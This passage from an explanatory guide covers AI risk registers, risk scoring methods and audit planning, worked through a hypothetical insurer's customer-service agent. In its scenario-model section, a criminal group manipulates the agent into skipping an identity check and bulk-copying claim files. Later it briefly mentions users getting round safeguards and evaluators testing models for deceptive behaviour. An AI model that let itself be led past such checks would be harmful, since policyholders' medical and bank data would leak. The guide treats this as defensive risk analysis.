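| Owner | AI supplier | Head of customer service, who can switch the agent off |
| Rating before controls | High | High |
| Controls | Guardrails, staff oversight | (1) The software passes a question to staff if it finds no matching clause in the customer's current policy. (2) Staff read conversations that the agent flags as doubtful. |
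| Evidence | Supplier's assurances | (1) In November 2026, testers asked 300 questions with no matching clause, and the software passed 291 to staff. (2) None yet. |
| Rating after controls | Low | Medium, counting only the first control |
| Next action | Monitor | The document manager removes old wordings by 15 January 2027. The risk team samples flagged conversations by 31 January. |
| Review | Ongoing | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the supplier changes the model, the firm issues new policy wordings, the agent gains new powers, or complaints about its advice exceed five a month |

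The owner has to be somebody inside the insurer who can change the system or stop using it. The supplier built the language model, but it is unsuitable as the owner because it does not know which policies the insurer sells and does not answer to the insurer's board. "Ongoing" is also a poor review date because the review can never be overdue.

Campos and colleagues recommend that senior managers own the risks and that a different executive run the risk management process. Someone who did both would be challenging their own decisions.

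### Fields for frontier developers and for agents

The UK toolkit provides a workbook for recording risks, their scores and the planned treatment. Teams may use an existing register instead if it tracks risks, controls and owners well enough for people to follow and update them. The two specialist frameworks are more demanding, in different ways.

| | UK government | Campos and colleagues | Khoo and colleagues |
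|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Public-sector teams using AI | Developers of the most capable models | Central teams overseeing AI agents |
| Where risks come from | Questions in nine categories | Taxonomies, red teaming and step-by-step scenarios of harm | The agent's components, design and capabilities |
| What the register adds | Scores and treatment | Measurements that trigger stronger controls | A failure mode, a hazard and suggested controls for each risk |

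Campos and colleagues propose six fields:

1. The risk owner.
2. The risk level before and after controls, for the company's riskiest model.
3. Indicators of the risk, such as a model's score on a hacking test.
4. The state of the controls, with indicators of how well they work, such as how often users get round a safeguard.
5. A mapping between the two sets of indicators, which sets out how strong the controls must be once the risk reaches a given level.
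6. An action plan with deadlines, responsibilities and resources.

The fifth field is the most unusual, and it would suit ordinary firms too. The insurer could decide in advance that if complaints about the agent's advice pass five a month, staff will check every answer about cover before the customer sees it. Such a rule is easier to agree before the complaints arrive, when nobody yet has a reason to explain them away. The list has no review date, although Campos and colleagues expect developers to update the register continuously. Most organisations would do better to add a review date.

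#### Deriving an agent's risks

An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions, so its risks depend heavily on what it can do. Khoo and colleagues, of Singapore's government technology agency and a Singaporean university, describe each risk in three parts. The first is an element of the system, which can be a component (such as memory or tools), a design feature (such as permissions) or a capability (such as making transactions). The second is a failure mode, in which the agent itself fails, somebody manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. The third is the resulting hazard, such as a data breach or misleading information.

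For the insurer's agent, the method quickly produces risks that the word "hallucination" does not suggest. A fault in the agent's memory might show one customer's medical details to another. Its permissions might let it change policies when it only needs to open claims. If the firm later decided to let the agent pay small claims, the team would look up the risks of business transactions and add entries for unauthorised payments and stolen payment credentials before switching the feature on.

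Khoo and colleagues supply a draft register, with controls for each risk, and apply it to two hypothetical agents. The first researches topics on the web. The fictional company scored its 38 applicable risks and set a minimum level for attention, which left ten risks requiring 17 controls. The second agent writes and deploys simple web applications for people who cannot program. It had 48 applicable risks, and 25 remained, partly because its owner set a lower minimum.

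These examples show how to carry out the procedure, but not whether it finds the right risks, and Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated it empirically. In their research agent example, the owner kept only risks that scored at least three out of five for impact and four for likelihood, which would exclude a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of three. The framework also concentrates on safety and security, so it has no equivalent of the UK toolkit's questions on how people can challenge a decision. The insurer could use it to find the agent's risks, then go through the toolkit's categories to find any that the framework missed.

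### One central register or many entries

Some organisations keep a separate register for AI, while others put AI risks in the general business register. A central AI register makes shared causes easier to see. If the insurer builds three more tools on the same language model, a single change by the supplier could affect four systems run by four different managers. The UK government encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the Government Digital Service and the science and technology department, so that officials can see which risks most need further work.

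The argument for using the general register is that the people responsible for AI risks usually manage similar risks already. The insurer's head of recruitment already managed the risk of discrimination in hiring before the firm had a CV model. If technologists kept a second entry in a separate register, the two entries would soon be inconsistent, and the board might never see the second. The Audit Office of NSW's findings support this concern. All ten agencies had an AI register, but only five had reviewed their risk management framework to take account of AI.

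The insurer would probably do best to record each risk once, in the general register, and label it with the AI system it concerns. The AI governance officer can then pull out all the AI entries and look for shared causes, and the head of recruitment still has only one entry to update. A frontier developer has a better case for a separate register, because it needs fields for model capabilities that would mean nothing to its property or payroll managers. Its board still has to see the most serious entries.

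### Review dates and triggers

AI systems can change without any action by the organisation using them. The insurer's supplier may update its language model overnight, and the agent may answer differently in the morning. The UK toolkit's triggers for reassessment include such changes to the system, shifts in the law or other outside conditions, and each test release. A fixed review date is still necessary because slow changes do not trigger a reassessment. For example, applicants' CVs may gradually come to differ from those the model learned from, perhaps because more people write them with AI.

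Triggers only work if somebody notices them. The supplier's notice of a new model will probably go to the IT department, which may not know that the head of customer service has made a model change a reason for review. The inventory should name the person who receives such notices and the risk owners who need to hear about them. The insurer should also try to get advance notice of model changes written into the contract.

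A review also needs up-to-date information. An Australian federal audit quoted by Accounting Times found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 AI models that the country's tax office built and deployed between July 2023 and May 2024. Without monitoring data, a reviewer can do little more than confirm the previous year's opinion. At Revenue NSW, a state agency, auditors found no accuracy targets for judging the AI's performance. Cyber Daily reports that the agency had also not reassessed whether its AI still met the state's ethical requirements, and that no rule obliged it to.

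### What public auditors have found

The broadest count is in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), which covers 70 central government organisations. They reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024), a presentation published under the court's Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer, explains the method. The auditors asked all 70 organisations for an inventory and relied on their answers. They interviewed 11 of the organisations in depth and left out military and national security systems.

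The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of the 433 systems. The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, adds that the same was true of a third of the systems that the organisations themselves classed as high-risk. The figure for high-risk systems is harder to excuse than the overall figure, because the 433 included 167 experiments and 141 systems that the organisations had already abandoned. An abandoned experiment with no risk assessment is less worrying than a live benefits system without one.

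The true number of high-risk systems may also be larger than reported. The court pointed out that organisations assess their own systems and have an incentive to class them as minimal risk because fewer requirements then apply. One organisation told the auditors that its classifications were provisional and that it expected to change some when it classified its systems properly. Only 5% of the 433 systems appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register.

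Other public audits used different yardsticks:

- At the US Department of Agriculture, 73 of the 82 operational AI uses had no authorisation to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision to accept a system's security risks. Two of the other nine lacked required records. The USDA Office of Inspector General blamed the department for putting adoption ahead of controls.
- At Australia's tax office, 74% of the AI models in production had no completed data ethics assessment in August 2024, according to the national auditor, the ANAO. The office had 43 such models in May of that year.
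- In New South Wales, auditors examined 15 AI projects. Four had no cyber risk assessment, and two had not gone through the state's AI assessment because they predated it.

Auditors in three countries found systems in use without the assessment they were looking for, including in organisations with an AI inventory. The audits' figures cannot be averaged into one rate, because a security authorisation is not equivalent to an ethics assessment. A missing document also doesn't prove that nobody considered the risk. All of these audits examined public bodies, so they are only weak evidence about private companies.

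### Signs of a neglected register

Some faults in a register are visible from reading it. If every entry has the same review date, or only the date has changed since last year, the reviews were probably a formality. Ratings that only ever go down are another warning sign. Campos and colleagues observe that managers at each level have reasons to pass good news upwards and hold back the bad, so senior leaders may see only a small part of what matters. If an entry is so generic that another company could copy it unchanged, its author has probably not looked closely at the system.

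Uncovering weak ownership takes a conversation. One of the UK toolkit's questions is whether the people responsible for AI risk have enough authority, staff and budget. A more direct test is to ask the owner what they could stop tomorrow. If a junior compliance analyst owned the insurer's entry on employment gaps, the answer would be "nothing", and the recruiters in New York could carry on as before.

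Untested controls are harder to spot from the register. The New South Wales auditors met this problem in cyber security, where organisations have used controls for much longer than in AI. Of the ten agencies they examined, nine had kept evidence for their ratings of their own security. The auditors asked those nine to support a sample of the ratings, and four could not fully do so. Two agencies said that they checked evidence only for requirements they had already rated as met, so nobody had verified how far they met the others. If the register has a separate column for evidence, as in the insurer's entries, missing evidence at least shows up as a blank.

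Risks to outsiders are the easiest to leave out, partly because of how organisations define risk. The UK toolkit and the general standard ISO 31000 both define it in relation to an organisation's objectives. Under that definition, a rejected applicant's lost chance of a job counts only if treating applicants fairly is one of those objectives. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. To correct for the narrower definition, an organisation can require every entry to state who outside the organisation could be hurt, and how. It can also ask those people, or groups that represent them, to read the entries. A charity that helps parents return to work might have raised the problem with employment gaps before the insurer's own staff did.

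## Scoring the risks and deciding what to do about them

The insurer's board accepts medium risks and refuses high ones, so its decisions depend on how managers rate each risk. Most organisations score each risk for likelihood and for potential harm, then multiply the two scores. This method is quick and ranks every entry in the register, but the ranking can be wrong.

### Likelihood times impact

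The UK government's toolkit scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Its impact table covers many kinds of harm, including complaints, staff turnover and press coverage. For money lost by the organisation, the bands are these:

| Score | Likelihood | Probability | Impact | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare | Under 5% | Negligible | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | Unlikely | 5% to 20% | Minor | £10,000 to £50,000 |
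| 3 | Possible | 20% to 50% | Moderate | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| 4 | Likely | 50% to 80% | Major | £200,000 to £1 million |
| 5 | Almost certain | Over 80% | Catastrophic | Over £1 million |

The risk score is likelihood multiplied by impact, so it runs from 1 to 25. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, usually with colours to mark low, medium and high scores. The insurer treats scores below 5 as low, 5 to 14 as medium, and 15 or more as high.

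The likelihood scale doesn't specify a time period, so the team has to choose one and use it for every entry. The insurer uses one year. A leak with a 4% chance of happening in any one year has about an 18% chance within five years, so using a five-year period would move it from 1 to 2 on the scale and double its score.

The toolkit suggests making the estimates by combining past records, measurements of the model's accuracy and bias, expert judgement, and trials before release. The insurer has complaints and test results for wrong answers from its customer-service agent. It has never had a leak through an AI agent, so its estimate of that risk is based mostly on judgement.

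One event can also do several kinds of harm. The toolkit lets a team either combine the impact scores using weights or take the highest. Suppose the insurer is scoring the risk that it unfairly rejects applicants with employment gaps. It gives this a likelihood of 4, and an impact of 2 for its own finances and 5 for fairness. An equally weighted average gives 4 × 3.5 = 14, a medium risk, while taking the highest gives 4 × 5 = 20, a high one. Taking the highest is better here, because a small cost to the firm doesn't reduce the harm to applicants. The 5 is still a matter of opinion, because the toolkit's fairness scale is a list of adjectives from "slight" to "severe".

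### Risk appetite

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation has decided to accept. A risk score of 12 has no consequences until somebody decides whether 12 is too high. The UK government wants departmental boards to approve the appetite for AI risk, and says defining it is the hardest part of the exercise.

The toolkit offers five levels of risk appetite: averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager. It defines them separately for each kind of risk, so a department can be open to financial risk and averse to security risk. It warns that appetite must be measurable, but its own definitions are mostly verbal, and some are hard to apply. On fairness, a minimal appetite allows projects with a "low chance" of harming people's rights, while a cautious one allows "little chance" of significant harm. On harm to people and the environment, the averse level rules out projects with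 a "high chance" of harm. Read literally, that is looser than the minimal level next to it. Departments should adapt these examples, as the toolkit tells them to.

The insurer's board has expressed its limit as a score, which at least lets managers tell when they have exceeded it. The board could add limits that don't depend on anyone's estimate, such as barring the customer-service agent from cancelling a policy without a person's approval.

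An organisation's risk appetite cannot make an unlawful risk acceptable. The toolkit's "eager" level for fairness covers projects with a high risk of unfair discrimination if the possible benefits are exceptional and the department takes steps to reduce the risk. If an employer copied this wording into its own policy, an applicant who sued for discrimination could use it as evidence.

### Avoid, limit, transfer or accept

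After comparing a risk with the organisation's risk appetite, the team chooses among four treatments. The insurer's agent can read claim files, which contain medical reports and bank details, so one risk in the register is a leak of those files.

| Treatment | Meaning | For a leak of claim files |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Give up the activity that creates the risk | Remove the agent's access to claim files |
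| Limit | Make the event less likely or less harmful | Let the agent open only one customer's file at a time, after an identity check |
| Transfer | Pass some of the cost or responsibility to somebody else | Buy cyber insurance, or make the supplier liable for part of the loss |
| Accept | Carry the risk as it stands | Record who accepted it, why, and until when |

According to the toolkit, avoiding a risk usually makes sense when its potential impact and the cost of controlling it are both too high, and accepting a risk makes sense when it is already within tolerance. It adds that teams often forget to plan a response, although responding quickly can greatly reduce the damage. For the leak, the plan would name the person who can cut off the agent's access at any hour.

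Transfer needs the most scrutiny. One of the toolkit's examples is telling users that they rely on the system's outputs at their own risk and must check them. If the insurer put that notice in its chat window, the agent would misinform just as many policyholders, but more of them would bear the cost. Similarly, insurance against a leak would pay the firm's bills, but the medical reports would still be public. Ziosi and colleagues exclude transfer and acceptance from their account of risk mitigation because neither reduces the harm.

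### Two risks in the wrong order

Suppose the insurer has money for one improvement next year. It can halve either the chance that claim files leak or the chance that wrong answers about cover lead to a batch of compensation claims.

| | Leak of claim files | Wrong policy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 4% | 60% |
| Loss if it happens | £20 million | £60,000 |
| Score | 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
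| Expected loss in a year | £800,000 | £36,000 |
| Score after halving the chance | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Expected loss after halving the chance | £400,000 | £18,000 |
| Yearly saving | £400,000 | £18,000 |

The expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size, which is roughly the risk's average yearly cost over a very long time. The leak's expected loss is 22 times that of the wrong answers, but its score is less than half as high. Halving the leak's likelihood would cut its expected loss by £400,000 a year and leave its score unchanged. A manager who has to show the board falling scores would therefore spend the money on reducing the wrong answers.

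Three features of the scales cause this. The top impact band has no upper limit, so a loss of £20 million scores the same as one of £1.1 million. The bottom likelihood band gives a 4% chance the same score as a 0.04% chance. The limits of the loss bands rise four- or fivefold at each step, while the scores rise by only one point. Both risks also count as medium, so the board might accept the leak without discussing it.

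### What researchers have found about risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that such errors are a general problem. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes and rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox concluded that organisations cannot allocate resources effectively from a matrix's categories, and that two people may give opposite ratings to the same risks.

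The errors are worst when more harmful events are less frequent. Cox argued that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", because choosing at random would give better results. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, count as high above 0.5, and always add up to 0.75. A risk with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low because it is low on both, and the product is 0.14. The matrix gives a medium rating to a risk with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1, because its frequency is high, but the product is only 0.065. Under these assumptions, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low.

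Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this effect in real data. They point out that severe events are often rare because people have already worked to prevent them. They took 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions and placed them in a matrix, using Canadian data on how common each was. The matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones, but risks in the low category differed in size by a factor of 1,000. The reversal that Cox predicted appeared only when they added four artificial data points, generated from the pattern in the real ones. Their study supports the criticism that matrices lose detail more strongly than the criticism that they can rank risks worse than random.

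Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, found that different assessors using a risk matrix could give the same hazard vastly different ratings, and that the ratings remained widely scattered even after long reflection and learning. They attributed the disagreements to the assessors' beliefs and worldviews. Jensen, Bird and Nichols (2022), in *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, describe part of this research, in which students rated photographs of places where someone could fall to their death. The students had received only basic instruction, so experienced assessors may do better.

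Jensen and colleagues also describe a survey of hospitals in England. Of the 100 that replied, 99 used a five-by-five matrix and multiplied the scores, but they divided the results into coloured bands in 28 different ways. A risk scored 12 could therefore need urgent action in one hospital and routine monitoring in another, and the insurer's cut-off of 15 is equally a matter of choice.

Readers of a finished matrix make mistakes too. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix compared flood risks no better, within the margin of error, than people who read a short paragraph. In the second, each step on the scales stood for a fivefold increase. People who saw the steps labelled 1 to 5 answered an average of 7.6 of 18 comparison questions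 correctly. Those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4, even though the researchers had told both groups about the fivefold steps.

The insurer could relabel its impact scale in the same way, since the loss bands rise at about that rate. The leak would then score 1 × 625 = 625 and the wrong answers 4 × 25 = 100, which puts them in the right order. Halving the chance of a leak would still not change its score.

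Colours also distort decisions. According to a leaflet from Cambridge's Winton Centre, where Sutherland's team worked, people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. At the insurer, a control that cut a score from 15 to 12 would turn a high risk into a medium one, and would probably get funding more easily than one that halved the chance of a £20 million loss.

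It is uncertain whether risk matrices improve decisions. The oil and gas industry uses them extensively, yet a master's thesis, *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), noted that the question was still unanswered. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, summarises a paper that found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve risk decisions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with matrices and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods.

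### The case for rough scores

The lack of evidence for matrices does not prove that organisations would do better without them. Vatanpour and colleagues, who confirmed some of the faults, still advise against abandoning the method. They think building a matrix can start a useful discussion among operational staff about what might go wrong and how well prepared they are. They want the results to inform decisions, not determine them. Jensen and colleagues add that broad categories save a team many hours of arguing over exact numbers.

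Rough scores also help to decide who handles each risk. An insurer with 80 risks in its register can't discuss them all at every board meeting, so it can require an executive to own any risk that scores 15 or more, heads of department to own the medium ones, and staff to review the low ones once a year. An occasional wrong score does limited damage here, particularly if the insurer makes an exception and shows the board every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely, which would have brought the leak to the board's attention.

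The defence is much weaker when an organisation uses scores to divide up a budget, because it then needs to know how much larger one risk is than another. The defence also does not justify letting the score decide whether a risk is tolerable. Jensen and colleagues note that the people who assess a risk often lack information needed for that decision, such as the costs and benefits of reducing it.

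### Ranges and expected loss

The simplest alternative is to estimate the probability and the loss directly, as ranges. The insurer's security team might put the chance of a leak at 1% to 8% a year and the cost at £5 million to £40 million. The expected loss is then between £50,000 and £3.2 million. If the chance of costly wrong answers is 40% to 80% and the cost is £30,000 to £120,000, the expected loss from them is between £12,000 and £96,000. The two ranges overlap only slightly, so the leak is very probably the larger risk, but a table of scores would not show the remaining uncertainty.

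Expected loss can also hide how severe a loss could be. A 4% chance of losing £20 million and a certain loss of £800,000 have the same expected value, but only the first could bankrupt a small insurer. Financial firms therefore also look at the whole distribution of possible losses. Two common measures are value at risk, the loss that a firm has a given probability of not exceeding, and conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases.

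Two measures can give very different figures for the same risk. If the leak has a 4% chance of happening each year and would cost the insurer £20 million, the insurer's value at risk at the 95% level is zero, because it loses nothing in 96% of years. Its conditional value at risk at the same level is the average loss in the worst 5% of years. That is £16 million, because the leak happens in four out of five of those years. A board that saw only the first figure might conclude that the leak was not a concern.

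These methods need records of how often an event happens and what it costs. They work better for wrong policy answers, which the insurer can count, than for leaks. If the chance of a leak is 4% a year, the insurer could easily go several years without one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can hide uncertainty and create false precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of harm. Discrimination is also hard to quantify. The insurer can estimate the compensation it would pay a rejected applicant, but that amount doesn't measure what the applicant lost.

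### Scenario models

When an event is too rare for a team to count how often it happens, the team can break it into steps and estimate the likelihood of each one. Campos and colleagues recommend this for frontier AI, using methods from nuclear power and aviation. An event tree starts from an initial event and follows what could happen next, while a fault tree starts from the failure and works backwards to its causes.

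For the leak, the insurer might use four steps:

1. A criminal group tries to extract claim files through the agent during the year: 80%.
2. Having tried, it gets the agent to skip the identity check: 50%.
3. Having done so, it finds that the agent's permissions let it read files in bulk: 25%.
4. Having started to copy files, it finishes before anybody notices: 40%.

Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4% a year. The model also shows where a control would help. If faster monitoring reduced the last figure from 40% to 20%, the overall chance would halve. Removing the agent's ability to read files in bulk would close this route altogether, probably at lower cost.

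The insurer has to estimate each percentage on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. A group skilled enough to get past the identity check is probably also good at avoiding notice, so the insurer would be wrong to base the fourth figure on ordinary fraudsters. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four figures is twice its true value, the true chance is 0.25%, one-sixteenth of the estimate.

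Ziosi and colleagues describe recent work on frontier models in which researchers start with the risk without AI, use test results to estimate how much an AI model would help an attacker at each step, and combine the estimates statistically. Researchers have applied this approach to nine models of cyber attacks. Where no data exist, they can ask experts. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Researchers might ask them which hacking task an AI model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points.

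### Pairing risk indicators with controls

Scenario estimates go out of date when a model changes. To track the risk between full assessments, Campos and colleagues' proposed register includes key risk indicators, which track the danger, and key control indicators, which track the safeguards. When a risk indicator reaches a set level, its paired control indicator must reach a matching level.

The matching level depends on the risk tolerance, the level of risk the developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set this tolerance, as in aviation, where the American regulator requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. As of their 2025 paper, no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance.

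They illustrate the pairing with a fictional case. A developer wants to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. It finds that once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, staying below that limit requires "security level 3", a standard for protecting the model from theft. The developer should forecast when a model will reach 60% and prepare the protection in advance. If a model reaches 60% before the protection is ready, development has to stop until it is. Protection from theft doesn't stop customers from misusing the model through the normal service, so the developer needs a separate control indicator for misuse.

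The insurer can apply the same idea to wrong answers about cover. This time it counts policyholders' losses instead of its own. Suppose the agent answers 40,000 questions about cover a year, and one wrong answer in 20 leads a policyholder to spend money they can't recover, on average £3,000. The board will tolerate £30,000 of such losses a year. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong answers that staff catch before the customer sees them. Then:

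yearly loss = 40,000 × *e* × (1 − *c*) × 1/20 × £3,000 = £6,000,000 × *e* × (1 − *c*)

To stay within the board's limit, *e* × (1 − *c*) must not exceed 0.5%. This gives the required level of control for each error rate:

| Wrong answers found in testing | Share of wrong answers that staff must catch |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | None |
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 75% |
| 5% | 90% |

If the supplier updates its model and the error rate rises from 1% to 2%, staff must catch 75% of the mistakes instead of 50%. The insurer can test this by adding known wrong answers to the queue and counting how many they catch. If staff can't reach 75%, the agent has to stop answering questions about cover until they can or the error rate falls.

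The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption that one wrong answer in 20 causes a loss of £3,000. An insurer can check that assumption against its complaints. A frontier developer has no comparable record of $500 million disasters, and Campos and colleagues concede that it is still hard to link capabilities to risks numerically.

### Rare and unprecedented harms

All four approaches work worst for the events that people most want to prevent:

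| Method | What it needs | Weakness for rare or new AI harms |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 | Agreed scales and a short meeting | One band covers every probability under 5%, and one covers every loss over £1 million |
| Ranges and expected loss | Records of frequency and cost | Without records, the ranges become too wide to rank the risks |
| Scenario models | Experts and evidence for each step | The model omits routes to harm that nobody imagined |
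| Paired indicators | A measurement closely tied to the harm | Nobody has seen the harm, so nobody can check the link |

Ziosi and colleagues report that frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger stronger safeguards. A capability shows that a harm is possible, but its likelihood also depends on who wants to cause it and the other obstacles they face. These thresholds are also poorly suited to risks such as discrimination, which cannot be identified from a model's performance alone.

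Many developers also assess "marginal risk", the risk that a new model adds to some baseline. If the baseline is the previous model or a competitor's, each release may look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 10% would together make it about 2.6 times as large. A fixed tolerance for total risk would prevent this, provided somebody can estimate the total.

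A safety margin is a partial remedy. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers must leave a margin between the estimated risk and the acceptable limit. It must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people bypass. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' own frameworks often omit this margin. For an unprecedented harm, the size of the margin is a guess, but recording it at least lets others challenge it.

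### Entries that share a cause

Registers usually score each risk separately, which can badly understate the danger when several share a cause. Suppose each of the four systems that the insurer might one day run on the same language model has a 10% chance a year of a failure that costs £150,000. Each risk scores 2 × 3 = 6, well within the board's limit.

If the four systems fail independently, the chance that all four fail in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If the only likely cause is a faulty update to the supplier's model, which would break all four at once, the chance is 1 in 10. The expected loss is £60,000 a year in both cases, so an insurer that compared only expected losses would miss that a year with losses of £600,000 is 1,000 times as likely in the second case. The losses in such a year may be even higher, because the insurer probably relies on the same call-centre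 staff to take over from every system that fails.

The insurer should add an entry for the faulty update itself, with the combined loss and a single owner, instead of summing the four scores. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard on risk assessment, which warns that users of a matrix cannot combine ratings or treat some number of low risks as equal to a medium one. The new entry would score only 2 × 4 = 8, but it would prompt its owner to ask for things that none of the four managers would have asked for alone, such as the right to stay on the old version while staff test the new one.

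Combining different kinds of risk into one judgement is harder. Ziosi and colleagues note that some industries accept an increase in one risk if they have reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. This may be reasonable when the same people face both risks, but the insurer could not reasonably offset more discrimination against job applicants with fewer wrong answers to policyholders. In their frameworks, frontier developers mostly judge each risk separately and often don't say how to judge the total, including whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

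Controls can also fail for the same reason. If the insurer checked the agent's answers with the same language model that produced them, the checker might make the same mistakes as the agent, and the register would list two controls that fail together. The insurer should not count the second control as a full reduction in risk until someone has tested it on answers that the agent got wrong.

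## Setting the scope, standard and access of an audit

Before auditors test anything, somebody has to decide which part of the organisation they will examine, what standard they will apply, how thorough they will be and what they may see. An auditee that wants a favourable report can influence all these decisions, and a reader who sees only the conclusion may never notice.

### From the register to an audit plan

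Gomez and colleagues describe five stages of risk-based audit planning, drawn from the IIA's standards:

1. The auditors learn the organisation's objectives, strategy and risk appetite, mainly from board papers and published commitments.
2. They identify and rank its risks, using incident records and earlier audits as well as managers' ratings.
3. They list everything they could usefully audit, which the profession calls the "audit universe".
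4. The head of internal audit turns the list into a plan with dates, working days and the skills required, and the board approves it.
5. The auditors carry out each audit, report what they find and later check that managers have fixed the problems.

In the third stage, the auditors trace how a risk could turn into harm and look for the controls along the way. For a leak of claim files, the insurer's scenario model already points to the identity check, the agent's permissions and the monitoring. The procedure for cutting off the agent's access is a fourth control to audit, and it deserves priority because it would also limit the damage from wrong policy answers.

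The usual rule is to spend the most effort where residual risk is highest. If the auditors had followed it literally, they could have missed the failing control in New York, because the entry on employment gaps still had a medium rating. Auditors should therefore also look for entries whose rating drops sharply because of an untested control. They can't rely on the scores alone, since the leak scored only 5 out of 25 despite its large expected loss.

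With 120 working days available, the insurer's plan for 2027 might look like this:

| Quarter | What to audit | Days | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Recruiters' reading of rejected applications | 15 | The control failed in New York, and nobody has tested the new version |
| Second | The agent's identity check, permissions and cut-off procedure | 35 | A leak could bankrupt the firm |
| Third | The CV model's scores | 25 | The model learned from past hiring decisions |
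| Fourth | How managers approve changes to AI systems | 15 | Every other control depends on it |
| Any | Unplanned work | 30 | New systems, incidents and risks missing from the register |

Auditing a frontier developer takes far more time. In Gomez and colleagues' illustrative plan, auditors spend 100 days on the company's tests of a model's hacking abilities, 100 on the filters that block harmful answers, and 80 on how the company responds to incidents.

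### Model, system or governance

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three layers. A model-level audit examines what a model can do and how it behaves. A system-level audit examines the technical and human arrangements around the model, such as permissions, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit examines who makes the important decisions, what they know when they decide, and who can overrule them.

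| Layer | Cost | Disruption to releases | How fast the conclusion dates | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High | High | Fast, as people find new ways round safeguards | Whether anyone would notice and stop a failure |
| System | Medium | Medium | At a moderate pace | How often the model fails in the first place |
| Governance | Low | Low | Slowly | Whether the technical controls work |
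| All three | High | Medium, if auditors spread out the work | Slowly, because one layer can reveal a change in another | Whatever the auditors did not sample |

The ratings of cost, disruption and dating are the researchers' judgements about frontier developers and may not apply to an ordinary firm. The insurer's auditors could examine the CV model fairly cheaply because the firm owns it and it does only one job.

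#### What a test of the language model would miss

Suppose an outside firm tests the language model behind the insurer's customer-service agent. It finds that the model answers 98% of questions correctly when it has the right policy in front of it. The firm could be right about the model, and the agent could still be unsafe for several reasons:

- The document store holds old policy wordings, so the model may accurately summarise the wrong clause.
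- The agent's permissions may let it open any customer's claim file.
- Staff may click through the conversations that the agent flags as doubtful.
- Complaints about wrong answers may go to a team that never tells the head of customer service.

The opposite can also happen. A model that often guesses may be acceptable if the surrounding software reliably passes doubtful questions to staff.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a sound finding about one part as a conclusion about the whole. This can happen when auditors examine a company's safest system and leave out a riskier one, or when the settings change after the audit. Components that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. A developer may protect its public service well but leave the model's files easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards.

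Tests of models are far more common than tests of whole systems. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that consider how an AI system's parts fit together or how it fits its surroundings. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Some audits covered less than their stated scope. One was meant to cover systems that classify skin cancers but measured only the models' accuracy. The search ended in November 2024 and covered published documents, so it provides little evidence of what companies do privately.

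Testing a whole application is possible. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot by NIST, the American standards institute, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The evaluators tested the models, tried to make the applications misbehave and ran field tests.

An audit of a frontier developer can also cover models that the public can't yet use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is too late for dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and would gain from the wider access it recommends, but other evaluators have also extended their scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which the nonprofit evaluator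 assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### The criteria

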